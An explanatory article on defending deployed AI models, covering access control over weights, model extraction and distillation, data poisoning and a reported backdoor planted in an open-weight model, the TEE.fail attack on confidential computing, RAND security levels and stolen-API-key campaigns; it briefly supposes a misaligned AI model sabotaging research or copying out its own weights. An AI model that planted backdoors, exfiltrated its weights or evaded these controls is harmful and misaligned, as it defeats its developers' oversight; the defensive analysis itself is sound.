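# Access control and API hardening for deployed AI models: protecting against reverse engineering and model poisoning

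## What a deployed model consists of, and how it can be attacked

A deployed AI model is one that an organization uses to answer requests from paying customers, its own staff or other software. Its core component is its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. Weights are expensive to make because they require computing power, processed training data and algorithmic refinements. For this reason, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, singles them out as a critical component to protect.

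A deployed model needs more than its weights to run. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), supply-chain guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released with agencies from several other countries, divides an AI system into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. An *artifact* is any stored file in these categories that the running system depends on, such as the weights, configuration, code or a dataset.

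An attacker may try to steal the model, either by taking the weights or by inferring from its answers what they do, which is loosely called "reverse engineering". Or the attacker may tamper with the data, the weights or the update process so that the model learns or contains something its owner never intended, which is called *poisoning*. Access control governs who can reach the weights, the data and the systems around them, usually on the principle of *least privilege*, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs. API hardening restricts what the model's public interface accepts and returns. Following one customer's request through the system, and then one update to the model, shows where each of these attacks and defenses applies.

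### One request

Suppose a small firm's software sends a contract to a provider's model and asks for a summary. The request arrives at the *inference API*, the network interface through which customers send inputs to a model and receive outputs. The request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the firm's account. The provider's software checks that the key is genuine (authentication) and that the account is allowed to use this model in this way (authorization).

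The request then reaches a gateway, a server between the public internet and the machines that run the model. A gateway typically counts the account's recent requests, rejects malformed or oversized ones, and picks a machine with spare capacity. A company that runs one model for its own staff may combine the account check and the gateway in a single program.

The serving machine is a computer with graphics processors or similar chips, and it keeps a working copy of the weights in memory. It cuts the contract into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, the *logit*, for each token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

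$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

and its *log-probability* is $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The machine picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the summary is complete. The second term in the log-probability is the same for every token, so an API that returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would give away the logits up to one shared constant. Some models also write intermediate text before the answer, working through the task. Where the provider withholds that text from the user, it is *protected reasoning*.

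Finally, an output filter, often a smaller model trained to recognize forbidden content, checks the summary before the API returns it. A log records the input, the output, the account and the time. The log is also sensitive because it now contains the firm's contract.

A customer can carry out two attacks using only this ordinary service. The customer can choose queries whose outputs reveal the model's parameters or structure, or can train another model on many of its answers, which is called *distillation*. Both are forms of *model extraction*, which means learning a model's parameters, structure or behavior by querying it.

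To steal the weights themselves, a thief has to reach a place where the file is stored or a machine that has loaded it. An intruder who breaks into the gateway through a software flaw still has to get from there to other machines or accounts, which is called *lateral movement*. The serving machine is an attractive target because, in an ordinary setup, the processor needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, even if the file is encrypted on disk. The thief then has to get a very large file out, and at this stage *egress control* limits where the system may send data and how much.

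### One update

The weights on the serving machine came from somewhere, and newer ones will replace them. An update starts with data: web pages, licensed collections, records of earlier conversations. Engineers then train a model from scratch or, more often, *fine-tune* an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specific dataset. In either case the training program adjusts the weights $w$ in small steps. For stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, each step is

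$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in a small random batch, and $\eta$ sets the step size. For each example $i$, the program measures the error, which is how far the model's output is from the desired one. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. Data poisoning is possible because anyone who supplies a training example contributes a term to the sum, and the formula does not account for where the example came from.

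In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes *data poisoning*, in which the adversary inserts or modifies training examples, from *model poisoning*, in which the adversary directly controls the model and its parameters. NIST finds model poisoning mostly in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants each send model updates to a central server. Either kind of poisoning may make a model perform worse or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the company used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, and that the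 model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

Attackers can also target the file that stores a trained model's weights. Saving a model to a file is called serialization, and some formats can store executable code alongside the weights. NCSC-NZ warns that if an attacker adds code to such a file, the code runs on the victim's machine when someone loads the file. The model itself may still work normally, in which case testing its answers would not reveal the malicious code.

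In the last step, release, someone approves the file and the system copies it to the serving machines. Two safeguards fit this step. *Two-person control* requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action. *Attestation* is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running, and an operator can demand it before sending weights to that machine.

Poisoning changes a model's weights, so the effect remains after the planted text is removed. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads a document while answering a request and treats part of it as an instruction. This leaves the weights unchanged, and removing the document ends the attack. The two are easy to confuse, and the same planted text can serve both purposes.

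### Exact parameters or similar behavior

People use "reverse engineering" for attacks with very different results. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts these attacks by how closely the copy $\hat{O}$ matches the original $O$.

*Exact extraction* would reproduce a model's architecture and every weight. Queries alone cannot achieve this for many kinds of network, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, ReLU is an operation that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A single ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one gives the same output for this and every other input. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. From inputs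 and outputs, an attacker can at most learn which family of indistinguishable networks the target belongs to.

*Functionally equivalent extraction* means finding any member of that family, so that $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$. *Fidelity extraction* is a weaker goal, in which the copy should agree with the original on inputs from some chosen distribution. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) stresses that this includes inputs the original gets wrong. In *task accuracy extraction*, the copy only has to be right as often as the original, so reproducing the original's mistakes doesn't help.

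Functionally equivalent extraction is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, $3k$ neurons wide, that can return zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the input space, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can take. Finding that fraction takes on the order of $p^k$ queries. For 8-bit image pixels $p$ is 256, so with $k = 10$ a network of 30 neurons requires about $10^{24}$ queries. But these networks were built to be hard to extract. In the same paper, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of a two-layer network from its double-precision outputs (necessarily up to the symmetries just described). Their theorem rules out an efficient method that works on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to extract. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. They cite earlier work that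 extracted a functionally equivalent network by measuring the power consumption of the chip running it.

Training a copy on the target's answers faces a different limit. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which a hypothetical attacker had all the training data and settings. The replica still reached at most 93.4% fidelity, because randomness in the two training runs made the models turn out differently. This limit hardly matters to someone who wants a useful product.

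Distillation is at this end of the range. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the classic form, the student learns from the teacher's whole probability distribution, with each probability raised to the power $1/T$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. A "temperature" $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, which gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the less likely answers. Customers of a language model often receive only text, so the student trains on that instead. Companies routinely distill their own models; the practice is *adversarial* when the teacher's owner has not authorized it, as in the campaigns that Executive Gov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* covers. The terms are often used interchangeably (Lawfare, for one, treats "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as synonyms),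 but the difference affects what a defender can do. A provider can round off or withhold the numerical detail that parameter recovery relies on, but it has to give customers the answers that a student trains on, because those are what they pay for.

Developers may also want to protect information that neither attack captures. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with knowledge of how to build models. This knowledge is held in source code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

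### Who attacks, and from where

What an attacker can try depends first on the access they start with.

| Attacker | Starting access | Attacks within direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An account and the right to send queries | Parameter recovery, distillation |
| Data contributor | A way to place text, images or labels where training will pick them up | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
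| Supplier | Control of a model, dataset, library or service that the organization takes in | Data or model poisoning, tampered files |
| Insider | Legitimate credentials inside the organization | Theft of weights, tampering at any step the job touches |
| Intruder | A stolen password or an unpatched flaw | Lateral movement, then whatever the new position allows |

The rows overlap in practice. If a provider trains on its customers' conversations, every customer is also a data contributor. An intruder who logs in with an engineer's password is indistinguishable from the engineer in most of the system.

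Vassilev, presenting the NIST taxonomy, lists the attacker's capabilities as control over the training set, the model and the source code, and query access. These cover the first three rows well and parts of the fourth. The intruder has no obvious place in the list because NIST deliberately leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. "Model extraction" in its scheme means extraction through queries, so a defender who worked from that list alone would miss the most complete form of theft, in which someone breaks in and copies the file.

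An attacker's skill and money matter as well as their starting position. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates how feasible each is for different classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

### The 2024 joint guidance

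*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is still the main government reference for organizations that run models made by others. NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published it in April 2024 as its first release, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for anyone who deploys and operates an externally developed AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threats and the stakes are high. That is somewhat broader than the audience MeriTalk described, which was defense contractors and owners of national security systems. The guidance does not cover organizations that only use a system someone else has deployed. It expands the deployment and operation sections of the 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*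 and refers readers to those guidelines for design and development.

A company running an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, has little to fear from customers copying the model, unless the company's own fine-tuning has made it valuable. It has more reason to worry that someone altered the file before it arrived. Microsoft and NVIDIA say in a joint paper, which Help Net Security covered in October 2026, that such a company may also have to supply the safeguards and monitoring that a provider would otherwise run.

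The recommendations come in three parts. The first covers the environment where the model is deployed, including who is responsible for it and where its network boundaries lie. The second covers continuous protection of the AI system's artifacts, API, behavior and weights. The third covers operation and maintenance, such as administrators' access, audits, patches and recovery. The agencies offer these as practices to adapt to local circumstances, and they give no measurements of how much protection each one provides or what it costs.

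The document is marked version 1.0, and no revision or successor seems to have appeared. The supply-chain guidance of March 2026, which NSA co-signed, still lists it as further reading. The agencies have instead published companion documents. NSA and its partners released a sheet on AI data security in May 2025 and another in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. NSA (2026) joined guidance on AI agents on 30 April. A sheet on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for messages between AI systems and other services, followed in May, according to *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026). The advisory on distillation came in September. The 2024 text does not use the word "distillation". By October, NSA (2026) was calling the center its "Super Intelligence Security Center", so later documents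 may appear under that name.

In the 2024 guidance, the agencies tell readers to adopt a "zero trust" mindset, which assumes that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. This assumption shapes much of their other advice. Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* gives the working rule as continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. For the request for a summary, this means that the serving machine should not accept an instruction merely because it came from the gateway, and that being on the company network should not be enough to let an engineer open the store where the weights are kept.

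## Access control over weights, data and pipelines

Under zero trust, the system must check each request separately. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a model's weights to a new machine. The access control system first establishes the *identity* behind the request, using either a password and a second factor or a cryptographic key. It then identifies the *action* (copying) and the *resource* (the weights file), and searches its set of rules, called the *policy*, for one that allows this identity to take this action on this resource. A well-built system denies the request if it finds no such rule. Whether or not it allows the request, it writes a *log entry* recording who asked for what, when, and with what result.

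A fake login page can capture both a password and a six-digit login code, so NSA and its partners ask for authentication that resists phishing. A physical security key resists phishing because it works only with the genuine site. An intruder with administrator rights may also try to erase the log, so *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends recording every sensitive action in a system that accepts new entries but no edits.

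### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control, an administrator sets permissions for each job function, such as release engineer, and everyone in that role gets the same permissions. RAND's most basic level of security uses a few predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. Attribute-based access control instead checks facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances at each request. A rule might let people run experiments on a model if they belong to its project, are using a company-managed laptop and hold an unexpired approval.

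The 2024 guidance accepts role-based control but prefers attribute-based control "where feasible". It doesn't argue for this preference, but attribute-based control has two advantages. First, it can require far fewer definitions. If permissions depend on four job functions, ten models and three environments (research, testing and production), a role-based system may need 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 roles, where a single rule with three attributes would do. Second, it can limit what someone can do with a stolen password. Whoever steals a researcher's password also gets the researcher's role, but may still fail a check on the laptop or on the date of the approval.

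Attribute-based access control is not always feasible, because someone has to keep the attributes correct. Anyone who can edit the staff directory or the list of managed laptops can in effect grant access to the weights. Auditors also find it harder to establish who can read a file when access depends on the circumstances of each request. A common compromise is to treat a user's role as one attribute among several.

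### Which stolen credential does the most harm

The table shows an example policy for a small provider. The release engineer cannot read the weights because approving a release only authorizes the pipeline to copy an encrypted file.

| Identity | Read weights | Run inference | Write training data | Approve a release | Change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Through a restricted interface | Yes | For own experiments | No | No |
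| Release engineer | No | For tests | No | Yes | No |
| Serving program | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data contractor | No | No | Into a holding area | No | No |
| Administrator | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose each credential works alone and never expires. A thief with the data contractor's credential can plant poisoned examples, one with the release engineer's can release a tampered model to every customer, and one with the serving program's can copy the weights. The administrator's credential is the worst to lose, even though its row contains a single "yes", because its holder can rewrite all the other rows. The thief could give a new account permission to read the weights, use it to copy them, and then restore the old policy.

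Two-person control removes most of that danger, because a second person must approve any policy change the administrator proposes. Releases need the same approval. NSA and its partners recommend this control for access to the weights themselves. RAND adds that nobody must be able to bypass the second approval, for example through a "force submit" option or permission to edit the underlying files directly. An intruder who controls two employees' laptops could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND's higher security levels therefore add a wait of at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to see the change and block it.

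With those approvals in place, the serving program's credential becomes the most dangerous one, because the program must read the weights to work and cannot wait for two people to approve access whenever its machine restarts. Developers have often given programs a permanent secret and stored it in a configuration file or in the code, where it is easy to leak. RAND cites a developer who scanned every package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud.

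A better arrangement is to give the program a credential that expires within minutes and is renewed automatically. A stolen 15-minute credential works for at most 15 minutes, while a permanent one works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it. RAND's security levels apply the same idea to staff, who from the third level upward have no persistent access and must renew their permissions periodically. But expiry does little against an intruder who stays on the serving machine, because a new credential arrives there every few minutes. The provider therefore also needs to check what software the machine is running before sending it the weights.

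### Releasing the key to a verified machine

Encrypting the stored weights makes such a check possible, because the provider can then decide which machine gets the key and on what evidence. A full version of the procedure has five steps.

1. The provider encrypts the weight file before release and puts the key in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and releases or uses them only under set conditions.
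2. The serving machine starts a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the result. The graphics processor (GPU) signs a report on its own state.
3. A key service checks that both signatures trace back to the chip manufacturers, and that the fingerprint matches software the provider has approved.
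4. If everything matches, the service releases the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The NSA and its partners recommend the HSM and advise against storing the keys with the encrypted model, because a single break-in would then give an attacker both. The signed evidence in the second step is called attestation. The protected area is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), and running a workload inside one is called *confidential computing*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The cloud operator's system software never holds the keys to the protected memory, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

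Stealing the serving program's credential is no longer enough to get the key. If the thief's machine runs different software, it will produce a different fingerprint, and the service will withhold the key.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program with a debugging command that prints the weights will pass every check. RAND therefore requires that the TEE run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. RAND also wants the TEE to generate the encryption key itself and never release it, which is stricter than the procedure above. Attackers could not steal the key in transit, but each machine would presumably need its own encrypted copy of the weights.

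Even audited operations may be unsafe in combination. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that current GPUs have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. One remedy they consider promising is to run only fixed bundles of operations that have been verified in advance, both individually and in combination.

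### What confidential computing costs

The encryption mostly slows communication and barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid measured this by running each workload with and without confidential mode on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced throughput when serving a model by about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems and by 30 to 40% with standard, unadjusted software. It reduced training throughput on all eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt.

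The large gap between tuned and untuned serving comes from the time the main processor takes to submit tasks to the GPU. Generating text requires a long series of small tasks, and confidential mode raises the time for each submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic test that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 submissions. Confidential mode increased the step's duration from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, or 2.4 times. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance so that the processor could submit it all at once, confidential mode increased the duration from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or about 4%.

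Measurements on the older H100 chip vary more. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured throughput losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that responses took about 21% longer with one model and 27 to 30% longer with another. These results don't strictly conflict, because delay and throughput are different quantities. Untuned software may also explain part of the difference.

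Several of these authors have a commercial interest. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and some of Zhu's team work at Phala Network, which makes software for running applications in TEEs. Chrapek and his colleagues, who are at ETH Zurich, a university, also report low overhead. A provider can probably expect an overhead of a few percent for serving if its engineers tune the software, but it should measure its own workload before relying on that figure. None of the benchmarks shows that the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid say they assume the security guarantee holds.

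### How researchers broke it

The guarantee has failed in practice. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of off-the-shelf electronics (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack device as an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

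The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted value $C$ depends only on a fixed key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $m$:

$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. An observer can therefore recognize repetitions without decrypting anything, which was enough in this case.

Chuang and colleagues targeted the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. They altered the operating system so that the relevant data passed through the memory module they were monitoring, and forced the processor to write to memory instead of its internal cache. To sign a message, the processor generates a secret random number $k$ and uses its digits to look up entries in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every table entry, then matched each lookup against their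 record to recover $k$ piece by piece.

For this type of signature, $k$ gives away the signing key. A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, with

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod n$$

where $z$ is a hash of the message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the secret signing key. Anyone who knows $k$ can solve for $d$:

$$d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod n$$

The researchers extracted the key after observing a single signature, and could then sign an attestation for any software on any machine. They also passed the GPU check while running unprotected workloads by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In the five-step procedure, a forged attestation like this would cause the key service to release the key to the weights.

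TEE.fail is one of several attacks on TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes Battering RAM, another interposer attack from 2025, which extracts secrets by making several memory addresses point to the same physical location. Some attacks have needed no hardware. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's TEE, and HyperTheft (2024) as an attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

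A thorough fix would require new hardware. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted these attacks because it encrypted the same data differently on each write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this feature on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. It has indicated that an update cannot fix existing processors. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

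How much this matters depends on who can physically access the machines. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail requires control of the operating system kernel as well as physical access. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope and expect customers to trust whoever runs the data center. This is reasonable for a developer with its own guarded building, where confidential computing still protects the weights from many remote intruders and from administrators who never enter the server room. It offers little reassurance to a developer who rents machines abroad and adopted the technology specifically to avoid trusting their operator. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure locations, so the key service should check where a machine is as well as what it runs.

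### RAND's security levels

Few organizations need every control described so far, and RAND tries to match controls to attackers with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures that concern access.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access for relevant staff only, multifactor login, access logs |
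| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, physical security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, two approvals for changes to sensitive code, no persistent access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, a 24-hour wait on changes to the weight interface, physically separate storage |
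| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone, lost keys are unrecoverable, weights on an isolated network or in specialized HSMs |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

These levels are based on expert judgment, drawn from interviews with about 30 people in government, industry and AI companies. Nobody has tested whether a system built to SL3 stops the attackers in its row. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but RAND specified that it must include protection against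 physical attacks, which GPU versions lacked in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues report in 2026 that commercial designs still treat such attacks as out of scope. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks that TEE can undermine both protections.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart and her co-authors belong to a nonprofit task force that wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and their first draft describes what that would take. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only signed code that has passed testing. Because construction and chip design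 take years, the draft focuses on what developers would have to start now.

### What developers claim

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described their protection of weights in general terms. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated the ASL-3 Security Standard, a tier of its safety policy. The announcement mentions more than 100 controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, a block on unapproved programs on employees' computers, and preliminary limits on outbound traffic. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. In the accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

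Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope in the same month. According to the version history of its policy, it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. The revision of 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats in general, so the two levels are not equivalent despite their similar names.

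OpenAI published its most recent account, *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. The overview lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and universal monitoring among the steps taken to secure internal development and use. It does not specify who holds the encryption keys, how many employees can access the weights or whether the serving machines use confidential computing, so outsiders cannot place these measures on RAND's scale.

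The overview mentions external testing only for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Those tests don't show whether someone could steal the weights, so both companies' statements on weight security are self-reported. By contrast, independent researchers have checked the chip makers' claims about TEEs and partly refuted them.

A serious outside check would resemble the one in RAND's SL3, in which the developer gives an elite external team the system's design, code and a set of employee credentials, along with enough money to attempt a complicated attack. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which is some evidence of interest in stronger measures, but the draft states that a contributor's name does not imply endorsement.

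### Researchers who need the weights

The strictest controls burden a developer's own researchers most. Customers need only the model's answers, but interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, may need to inspect or change its weights many times a day. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software fails its SL3 requirements because it gives full access to the weights, and it offers three replacements.

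One way to limit access to weights is to provide a narrow interface that the security team has certified. For fine-tuning, researchers could send inputs to the model and receive the outputs of its final layer, then send back error gradients for that layer and receive gradients for the inputs. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a short loop can extract the whole model with it. RAND warns that an engineer could also recover the weights through a function that runs the model with an error measure the engineer chooses.

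Another option lets researchers run any code in a secure environment but limits how much output they can take away. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, a single account would need 1,000 months to copy a 1-terabyte model. All 50 together would need 20 months, or 5 months if the thief accepted a version compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. Full use of the quotas would release 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, while RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1%. The individual quotas are therefore safe only with a much lower limit on all accounts combined.

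For work that fits neither arrangement, researchers can use the weights freely in a room with no network connection, but they may not carry storage devices in or out. This is the most flexible option and the hardest to extend to a large staff. RAND would allow at most 50 people to use this isolated setup, 100 to use the output-limited environment and only 20 to copy the weights.

Experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Their estimates of how much it would reduce productivity varied just as widely, and neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues measured the effect. The SL5 draft would slow research further because all code in an enclave must first be tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues concede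 that training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

### The insider with legitimate access

The controls described so far rely on authorized people being honest, or at least on no two of them conspiring. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Even a loyal employee may leak weights. RAND notes that a foreign agency can pose as anyone, and will tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the leak serves transparency. An agency may also train candidates before they apply for the job, so that they arrive with clean records.

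Access control can limit what an insider can do. If nobody can read the weights directly, an insider has to extract them through an interface, and the logs will show unusual volumes of data. Two-person control means the insider must deceive or recruit a colleague. Both measures also work against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. They do less to protect employees' know-how, for which RAND proposed a separate set of five security levels in 2026.

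The remaining controls involve vetting and monitoring staff. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. It also recommends that staff know how to report concerns. A US Defense Department report examined convictions for data theft by employees and found that in almost 40% of them, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with vetting that ranges from basic checks to interviews with the person and their references. Even staff at the top level would work under two-person rules in the most sensitive areas.

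Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a company can feasibly get to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough. A company lacks the legal powers and intelligence files that a state uses to vet its own staff. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government or new legislation.

The SL5 draft also counts a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider, since it might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. A model that works as an agent inside the company has a program identity and credentials like other software, so least privilege and two-person control apply to it too. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against state attackers to cover much of this risk, and have left measures specific to AI insiders for a later revision.

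## Accounts, keys and rate limits at the API, and the campaigns that evade them

A developer can vet its employees, issue their laptops and require a colleague to approve what they do. It knows much less about its customers, many of whom sign up with an email address and a payment card and expect to use the model within minutes. Most API controls therefore apply to accounts, and their effectiveness is limited by how well the developer knows who is behind each one.

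### What a key allows

The API key in each request serves as a password. A careful provider stores only a *hash* of the key, the output of a function that is impractical to reverse. When a request arrives, the API hashes its key and looks for a match among the stored hashes. A thief who copies the database can't use the hashes to gain access, because the API does not accept a hash in place of a key.

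A matching key identifies the account but not the sender, since anyone who has the key can use it. The damage a thief can do depends on what the API authorizes that key to do. An API has many *endpoints*, each an address for one operation, such as generating text, uploading a file, fine-tuning a model or creating another key. The provider has to check permissions at every endpoint, including whether the file or model in the request belongs to the account. If its engineers forget that check on file downloads, a customer could fetch another customer's training data by guessing a file number.

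Customers can also limit their own keys through *scoping*. The firm that sends contracts to be summarized could create a key that works only for text generation, with one model, from the firm's own network addresses and up to a monthly spending cap. A thief could not use that key from another network, or use it to fine-tune a model or create more keys. *Rotation* limits how long a stolen key works. The firm creates a second key, switches its software over and revokes the first. If it does this every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 15 days on average.

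### Stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how one French-speaking criminal collected credentials. Anthropic suspects him of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Software on ten rented cloud machines downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took their code apart and searched it for secrets that developers had left inside. It then posted the working credentials to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types.

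Members of the same collective also took AI API keys during break-ins, and one attacker used such a key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Rotating the key weekly would have limited that use to seven days. Restricting the key to the owner's network might have prevented it, unless the attacker could send requests from inside that network.

A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. His scanner searched public containers (packaged copies of software that developers share) for keys, tested them and rotated among the ones that worked. This mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Such a thief looks to the provider like an established customer with a payment history, and the provider bills the key's owner for the thief's requests.

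Keys can leak through AI systems too. Another group planted malicious instructions in the automated testing system of a company that sells AI services, and this exposed the keys the company used to access several AI providers. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping keys out of reach of any model that reads text from strangers.

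Anthropic also states that all the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that the thieves did not compromise its own systems. This is plausible, but only Anthropic can check it. If it is true, much of a provider's key security depends on customers, who may never limit a key's scope or rotate it unless the provider requires them to.

### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how fast an account can send requests. A common design is the *token bucket*, whose tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a model processes. Each account has a bucket that holds at most $b$ permits and gains $r$ permits per second until it is full. A request uses up one permit, and the API refuses requests while the bucket is empty. If the bucket held $n_{\text{old}}$ permits at the last check, then after $\Delta t$ seconds without a request it holds

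$$n_{\text{new}} = \min(b,\; n_{\text{old}} + r\,\Delta t)$$

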